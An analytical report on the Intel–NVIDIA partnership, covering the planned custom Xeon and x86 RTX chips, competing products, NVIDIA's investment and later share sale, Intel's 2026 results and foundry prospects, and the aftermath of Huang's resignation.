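Intel gave its clearest description of the chip on January 22, 2026, when Tan said the company was working with NVIDIA on "a custom XEON fully integrated with their NVLink technology" for AI host nodes (Intel, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* for the fourth quarter of 2025, 2026). Because NVLink is built in, the chip is unlikely to be just an existing Xeon with adjusted power and frequency, a possibility ServeTheHome had raised. Tan's prepared remarks didn't include a launch date, core count or manufacturing process.

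Intel named neither joint chip in its prepared remarks in April and July. In April, its finance chief, David Zinsner, reported that NVIDIA had chosen the ordinary Xeon 6 as the host for the DGX Rubin NVL8, a new system with eight GPUs. This is good business for Intel, but it continues the arrangement that existed before the deal. In July, Tan promoted Intel's work on purpose-built chips by citing a security processor for Fortinet, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the second quarter.

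Intel also left the joint chips out of its main presentations at Hot Chips, an engineering conference, in August. According to Wilson's *Intel reveals three next-gen architectures for AI workloads*, Intel presented a data-center GPU, a mainstream PC chip and its next Xeon, Diamond Rapids.

This is only weak evidence of trouble. NVIDIA is the customer and may want to announce the CPU itself. A new server CPU also commonly takes three years or more to develop, and the companies announced the plan less than 15 months ago. Still, they have not published a schedule, so outsiders can't tell from their public statements whether the chip is on time.

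Intel's supply problems could become another obstacle. On October 29, 2026, Tan said Intel couldn't meet demand for its existing server CPUs, partly because of a shortage of packaging materials, as Martin reported. If those shortages last until the custom CPU is ready, Intel may have to choose between making it and making more ordinary Xeons.

### Does NVIDIA's Vera compete with it?

NVIDIA designed Vera to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, but now also sells the CPU separately. "We never thought we would be selling CPUs standalone," Huang said in March 2026, and predicted it would be a multi-billion-dollar business. NVIDIA offers whole racks of Vera CPUs for running agents and their tools, the same work that Tan expects to increase demand for Xeons. Huang also claimed that Vera delivers twice the performance per watt of any other CPU.

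Vera competes directly with Intel's existing server CPUs. *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* (Liang, 2026) calls Xeon and AMD's EPYC its natural rivals, but suggests that NVIDIA may also be aiming at the CPUs that Amazon and Google design for themselves. Those two companies already run a lot of software on Arm, so Vera wouldn't require them to abandon x86.

The custom x86 CPU has the narrower purpose of serving customers who depend on x86 software. Vera can't serve them well, however fast it is. NVIDIA chose Xeon 6 for a new Rubin system even though Vera was available, which suggests it still sees demand for x86 hosts.

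NVIDIA nevertheless has a financial reason to prefer Vera. It keeps the profit on its own CPU but has to pay Intel for an x86 one. It also expected $20 billion from Grace and Vera this fiscal year, ten to twenty times Danely's estimate for the custom x86 CPU. NVIDIA will probably offer Intel's chip to customers who insist on x86 and Vera to everyone else.

Vera will probably also benefit from the wait for Intel's chip. Companies that need a 72-GPU system today have to prepare their software for Arm, which gives them less reason to return to x86 later. New software for AI agents may never depend on x86 at all. The objection therefore suggests that the later Intel's chip arrives, the smaller its market will be, but it doesn't show that the chip is pointless.

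Intel has been hedging too, by developing its own data-center GPU and agreeing to combine Xeon CPUs with AI accelerators from SambaNova, a smaller competitor of NVIDIA. In October 2025 Intel described the NVIDIA work as an additional market that it would pursue for years, according to the summary in StatementDog's *英特爾 (INTC) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Calling the market additional seems a little optimistic for the data-center chip, since some of its sales would replace Xeons that Intel already sells for NVIDIA's smaller systems.

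### How the PC chip would work

Intel already assembles PC processors from chiplets, which it calls tiles, with separate tiles for parts such as the CPU cores and the graphics. In *Intel reportedly planning new processors with integrated Nvidia GPUs*, Silva suggests that Intel could keep its own CPU and system tiles and add a custom graphics tile from NVIDIA. The NVIDIA tile might also contain the circuits that drive displays and process video. This is informed speculation, since the companies have published no diagram of the chip.

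Most laptops with NVIDIA graphics today use a separate GPU, which needs its own memory and takes up space on the circuit board. Putting the graphics in the same package as the CPU can make a laptop smaller and reduce the power used to move data. But the graphics then share the package's power and cooling with the CPU, so they are unlikely to match NVIDIA's largest laptop GPUs.

The chip would best suit thin gaming laptops and small workstations, where integrated graphics are usually too slow and a separate GPU is hard to fit. PC Gamer also sees a use in handheld gaming PCs. Buyers would get NVIDIA's RTX features, such as hardware for realistic lighting, and could run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform. NVIDIA would also benefit from having more machines that run CUDA, because Huang has long argued that a large installed base attracts developers. Most laptops with integrated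 graphics aren't part of that base.

### Its rivals, including the companies' own chips

Intel's Arc graphics would overlap with the joint chip, but Intel has kept developing Arc while it waits for NVIDIA's chiplet. In July 2026 Intel reported more than 40 PC designs with integrated Arc graphics, including some for gaming, and it had just introduced the Arc G-Series for handhelds. Alex_Intel expected Intel to use Arc only in ordinary laptops. The G-Series doesn't fit that plan, although Intel might still adopt it in 2028. An NVIDIA chiplet would presumably cost Intel more than its own graphics, so cheaper PCs are likely to keep Arc in any case.

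TechSpot expects the joint chip to challenge AMD's high-end laptop processors. If the x86 RTX SoC arrives in early 2028, AMD will have had more than two years since the announcement to improve on its Strix Halo. NVIDIA's advantage would come from its graphics and software, but the CPU side would still depend on how Intel's cores compare with AMD's, as Danely pointed out in 2025.

NVIDIA also has a competing product, RTX Spark. This PC chip, developed with MediaTek and launched in June 2026, combines an Arm CPU with RTX graphics, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA/Intel Partnership Could See an x86 Processor Paired with RTX Graphics Released*. PC Gamer reports that NVIDIA plans a 2028 version with its newer Rubin graphics. PC Gamer also expects Intel's chip to use Rubin, so PC makers could choose between two processors with similar NVIDIA graphics in the same year.

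The main difference would be compatibility, because an Arm PC has to translate x86 games and programs that developers have not adapted for Arm. Translation slows them somewhat and occasionally fails. If translation improves enough by 2028, RTX Spark could take many of the joint chip's intended customers. NVIDIA would earn money from either chip, but Intel would have no share in RTX Spark.

### Where the 2028 date comes from

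On June 15, 2026, Turkish technology journalist Erdi Özüağ posted that Intel's current roadmap put its first x86 processors with RTX graphics in the first quarter of 2028. He thought Intel might unveil them at CES, the electronics show held in Las Vegas each January. Özüağ claimed to have seen the roadmap, according to Tech4Gamers' *Intel CPUs With NVIDIA RTX Graphics Will Reportedly Launch in Q1 2028*.

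Many publications gave the 2028 date, but they were repeating a single report. *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028* (Liang, 2026) attributes it to the website VideoCardz, which got it from Özüağ. HotHardware's *Leaked Intel SoC Plan Pairs x86 CPUs With NVIDIA RTX Integrated GPUs* adds some support by mentioning earlier leaks that also pointed to 2028, but those are unconfirmed too. Neither company has announced a date.

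TechSpot describes leaked reports of a chip called Serpent Lake that would use CPU cores from Titan Lake, a future Intel generation. Silva thought Intel might adapt Panther Lake or Nova Lake instead. Panther Lake went on sale around the start of 2026, so a newer design seems more likely for a 2028 product.

The target could easily slip. In January 2026 Tan said Nova Lake, Intel's next PC processor, would arrive at the end of the year. By December 1 Intel said only that it was "arriving soon". Roach (2026), in *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4*, expected the company to reveal it in January 2027. That would be a short delay at most, but Nova Lake was much closer to completion than the joint chip is now.

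A 2028 launch could avoid the worst of the current PC slump. Martin reported that Intel expects high memory prices to hold back PC sales through at least the first half of 2027. If memory is still expensive in 2028, a premium laptop chip would be harder to sell, particularly if its graphics need a lot of shared memory to perform well.

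## What the investment has done for Intel's finances and factories

NVIDIA's $5 billion was useful to Intel when it arrived, but Intel has since raised far more from ordinary investors. By early December 2026, neither company had confirmed that Intel was packaging NVIDIA's GPUs or manufacturing NVIDIA-designed silicon. NVIDIA had made a large profit on the shares and cut its holding by a quarter.

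### How much $5 billion matters to Intel

The investment equaled 28% of Intel's planned gross capital spending for 2025 and about 9% of its $52.9 billion in revenue that year. In October 2025 David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said in the company's third-quarter release that the money from NVIDIA, SoftBank and the government would "increase our operational flexibility". Intel did not receive NVIDIA's share until late December.

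Intel raised much more in August 2026, when it sold $23 billion of shares, according to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). Intel (2026) first proposed a $15 billion sale on August 10, and some reports give that figure. It then raised the total to $20 billion, selling 210,526,315 shares at $95 each, and gave the banks an option to buy another 31,578,947, according to its pricing announcement (Intel, 2026). A Form 8-K confirms the agreement with the banks (Intel, 2026). The final total matches full use of the option, since 242,105,262 shares at $95 come to $23.0 billion before fees.

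Intel sold about 13% more shares than it had sold NVIDIA, for 4.6 times as much money. At $95 a share, it could have raised NVIDIA's $5 billion by selling 52.6 million shares instead of 214.8 million. Intel couldn't have known in 2025, when its stock traded near $25, that the price would rise this much. Russ Mould of AJ Bell, quoted by Euronext, thought it made "perfect sense" to raise money after the share price had risen five-fold. He blamed Intel's need for money partly on the $82 billion it had spent buying back its own shares in the 2010s.

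NVIDIA's investment probably helped a little in making the August sale possible. Intel's stock rose $5.67 on the day of the NVIDIA announcement, which is roughly 8% of the $73 or so it had gained by August 10, 2026, from its close before the announcement. Most of the rise came between April and June 2026, and at least one press account credited a deal with Apple. The one-day figure leaves out any later benefit from NVIDIA's endorsement, such as making other companies more willing to deal with Intel, which nobody can measure well.

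Intel's own business has also started to produce a lot of cash. Blackwood reports that Intel had $5.1 billion of operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the $5 billion NVIDIA invested.

### What NVIDIA's shares have been worth

NVIDIA reports its Intel shares on Form 13F, a quarterly US filing that lists an investor's holdings of certain US-traded securities on the last day of the quarter. Its filing for September 30, submitted on November 16, lists 161.1 million Intel shares, down from 214.8 million on June 30, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026).

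| Date | Intel shares held | Value of the holding | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 214.8 million | $7.9 billion | about $37 |
| March 31, 2026 | 214.8 million | $9.5 billion | about $44 |
| June 30, 2026 | 214.8 million | $30 billion | about $140 |
| September 30, 2026 | 161.1 million | $19.4 billion | about $120 |
| November 16, 2026 | 161.1 million, assuming no further trades | $8.9 billion | $55.47 |

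The December value comes from Fintool, and the March and June values come from Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026). The September value fits the share price of about $120 in AktienCheck's *Intel-Aktie* (2026). The November value is 161.1 million shares multiplied by that day's closing price of $55.47. NVIDIA paid $3.75 billion for those shares, or $23.28 each, so it still had a paper profit of about $5.2 billion.

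NVIDIA's Intel holding lost about $10.6 billion in value between June 30 and September 30. Roughly $4.1 billion of that came from the lower share price, and the other $6.5 billion is the September 30 value of the 53.7 million shares no longer in the holding. The further loss of $10.5 billion by November 16 came entirely from the share price, unless NVIDIA traded again.

A Form 13F lists holdings rather than trades, so it gives no sale price, date or motive. NVIDIA could have sold at any time from July through September. The holdings listed were 47 days out of date when NVIDIA submitted the filing, so it could have sold more shares or bought some back by then.

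NVIDIA probably recovered its original $5 billion by selling 53.7 million shares, while keeping three quarters of its shares. It needed an average price of about $93 a share to do so. Intel's stock was at about $140 when the quarter began, $95 in the August offering and $120 when the quarter ended. At prices from $95 to $140, the sale would have brought in between $5.1 billion and $7.5 billion.

NVIDIA's accounts don't show whether it has sold any Intel shares. In its quarterly report to July 26, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) recorded $7.2 billion from selling equity securities over six months, but that total combines all its holdings. NVIDIA still had every Intel share on June 30, so any sales of Intel shares in that total must have happened in July. The report also shows $23.7 billion of gains on equity securities, about a sixth of NVIDIA's pretax profit for the six months. Much of that gain probably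 came from Intel, since the value of NVIDIA's stake rose by about $22 billion between the end of December and the end of June.

AktienCheck asked whether the sale was a warning or just profit-taking. Profit-taking seems more likely. NVIDIA had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities on July 26, so it hardly needed the money. But Intel made up almost half of the $63.4 billion of holdings on NVIDIA's June Form 13F, which is a good reason to sell some. NVIDIA sold a quarter of its original holding, to the precision reported. That looks more like a decision to trim the position than the start of a hurried exit, though NVIDIA hasn't explained the sale.

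A company can also keep working with a partner after selling its shares in it. Fintool reports that NVIDIA sold all its Arm shares in the last quarter of 2025, and NVIDIA has continued to build and sell Arm CPUs. Canceling or delaying the joint chips would be much stronger evidence than this sale that NVIDIA wanted to leave the Intel partnership.

### Why Intel's shares fell after a good quarter

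*Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel released its third-quarter results on October 29, 2026, and that its shares fell about 16% in after-hours trading. Revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion, and data-center revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, Intel's fastest growth in that business in 15 years. Its operating margin was 15.3%, up from 5.0% a year earlier.

Intel's forecast for the fourth quarter fell short of analysts' expectations, mainly on profit. Intel expected revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, and the middle of that range was less than 1% below the $15.61 billion that analysts expected. But it forecast adjusted earnings of only 25 cents a share, compared with the 44 cents analysts had expected. Intel also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 43.0% to 37.1%.

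Much of the bad news came from PCs. Revenue in Intel's PC division fell 5% from a year earlier to $8.1 billion, though it was still higher than the data-center division's. Intel expected the memory shortage to keep holding back PC sales into 2027. AI data centers are using much of the available memory, so the boom that helps Intel sell server CPUs is also making PCs more expensive.

These results don't fully explain the fall in the share price. A 16% drop from the September 30 price would have left the stock near $101, but it closed at $55.47 on November 16. Investors must have had other reasons to sell, before or after the results. NVIDIA's disclosure can't have been the main one, because the stock had lost more than half its value by the day NVIDIA filed it.

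### How much of the recovery comes from NVIDIA

Very little of Intel's revenue growth can come from the joint chips, since neither is on sale. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's data-center revenue rose about $3.2 billion from a year earlier, more than the $2.9 billion increase for the whole company. Intel credited demand from large cloud companies, smaller cloud providers that specialize in AI, and other businesses. According to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), Tan's immediate priority was to make more Xeons to meet that demand.

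AMD has no similar agreement with NVIDIA. Its data-center revenue grew 97%, faster than Intel's 78%, according to EconoTimes. The comparison is imperfect because AMD's figure also includes AI GPUs, but it suggests that a company selling server CPUs could do very well in 2026 without NVIDIA as a shareholder.

The shortage of Intel's chips began before NVIDIA's money arrived. In October 2025, Intel said that demand exceeded supply and that it expected the shortage to continue into 2026. The cash may have made it easier to expand production, but Intel hasn't linked any particular expansion to NVIDIA's investment.

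NVIDIA also helps Intel by continuing to buy Xeon CPUs for its eight-GPU systems and by selling GPUs, which encourages customers to build data centers that need many more CPUs. Both effects could be worth more to Intel than the investment, but neither company has published how much Intel earns from NVIDIA.

One possible exception is Intel's custom-chip business, which designs chips for particular customers. Martin reports that its revenue more than doubled in the third quarter. NVIDIA could be paying Intel to develop the custom x86 CPU, but there is no public evidence that such payments contributed to the increase.

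### What Intel's factories do for NVIDIA

Intel's factories could earn money from NVIDIA by making Intel's x86 chips, by packaging NVIDIA's GPUs, or by making chips that NVIDIA designed. The companies have confirmed only the work on x86 chips, though press reports often call all three a "foundry deal".

The Xeons that NVIDIA buys, and later the custom x86 CPU, help keep Intel's factories busy. But these are Intel products, so the foundry's direct customer is another part of Intel. The foundry still depends heavily on such internal sales. It had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58%, but Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of transactions between its divisions when calculating company revenue. The difference suggests that outside customers paid the foundry roughly $0.4 billion, or about 6% of its revenue. That would be more than the $307 million they paid in all of 2025. Some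 of the increase may come from Altera, a chip business that now counts as an outside customer because Intel no longer consolidates it in its accounts.

Intel could earn outside revenue by packaging NVIDIA's GPUs while TSMC continued to make the silicon. A large AI GPU contains several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory, which have to sit very close together to exchange data quickly. Intel's main technology for this, EMIB, connects neighboring chips through small silicon bridges embedded in the base of the package. Intel is investing in a newer version, EMIB-T, which also carries power and signals vertically through the bridges.

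NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that Intel will package any of its GPUs. In 2025, the companies discussed Intel's Foveros packaging for the x86 RTX SoC, but that chip is Intel's own PC product. An order to package NVIDIA's data-center GPUs would be separate and probably much larger.

Manufacturing NVIDIA's chips would be the biggest change for Intel and the hardest to arrange. NVIDIA would have to adapt its design to an Intel process using a process design kit, the set of rules and software files that describes what the factory can make. Intel released version 0.9 of the kit for its 14A process in October 2026, according to Blackwood. That version is nearly final, so customers can do serious design work with it, but its release doesn't mean they have ordered chips.

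Neither company has confirmed an order of this kind. The press reported in late 2025 that NVIDIA had tested Intel's 18A process and stopped. Intel didn't announce any major foundry customer with its October 2026 results. Tan said Intel was "engaged with a couple of highly strategic customers" and increasingly confident in 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. He also described "multiple potential customers" for 14A, which suggests that Intel was still trying to turn interest into orders.

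### The report about NVIDIA's Feynman GPUs

The most specific claim of a larger deal came on July 23, 2026, when Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* that Intel would provide packaging and wafers for Feynman, a future generation of NVIDIA GPUs. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips. It would matter a great deal to Intel whether a wafer order covered the main GPU or only a smaller supporting chiplet, and it could be either.

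The evidence was weak. The website tagged the article as a rumor, and its latest source was a pseudonymous account on X that called its own source "bulletproof". The account was responding to a post by industry analyst Patrick Moorhead about Intel's plan to spend more on factories and packaging, but that post wasn't the source of the claim about NVIDIA.

Mujtaba also pointed to Tan's comment on the same day's earnings call that the extra spending reflected confidence in "customers across all of our business units", particularly where Intel had long-term agreements. That confidence could reflect a Feynman order or strong demand for Intel's own Xeons. Blackwood later described a multiyear Xeon agreement with Oracle, for example. Tan said most of the new spending would go to chip manufacturing because those factories cost much more than packaging plants, so the spending plan doesn't identify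 a packaging customer either.

Less than three weeks after the report, the risks listed in Intel's share offering announcement still included its efforts to win commitments from "potential significant external customers" for 14A and other advanced processes. Companies often reuse this language, so it doesn't disprove the story. Tan also refuses to name foundry customers, so Intel's silence isn't strong evidence against an order. A Feynman deal remains possible, especially for packaging, but the public evidence is too weak to count it as a result of the 2025 investment.

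### After Huang's resignation

NVIDIA's investment gave Intel $5 billion in cash. Intel issued about 215 million new shares to NVIDIA at $23.28 each, and the sale closed in December 2025. The benefit to Intel's factories is less certain. Under the agreement announced in September 2025, Intel will design x86 processors for NVIDIA's data center systems and PC chips that include NVIDIA graphics, but NVIDIA did not commit to having Intel manufacture its own chips.

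Huang had been the partnership's main public advocate at NVIDIA and was on good terms with Tan. Mujtaba's article links to an account of a Carnegie Mellon doctorate ceremony where Tan placed the academic hood on Huang and promised "exciting new products" with NVIDIA. A new chief executive might care less about the project, particularly if Vera keeps selling well. But Huang's departure can't have caused the share sale shown in NVIDIA's latest Form 13F, because NVIDIA sold those shares by September 30, while he was still in charge.

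In NVIDIA's announcement of the resignation, which didn't mention Intel, the board said it expected "customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption". On November 17 Kress told analysts that it was "business as usual", and Harvey Jones, the new chair, said the board had no intention of bringing Huang back, though Trump has claimed otherwise.

In its results that day, NVIDIA also said its roadmap was on track and that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a new 72-GPU system that uses NVIDIA's own Arm CPU. Neither company appears to have said anything specific about the partnership since Huang left.
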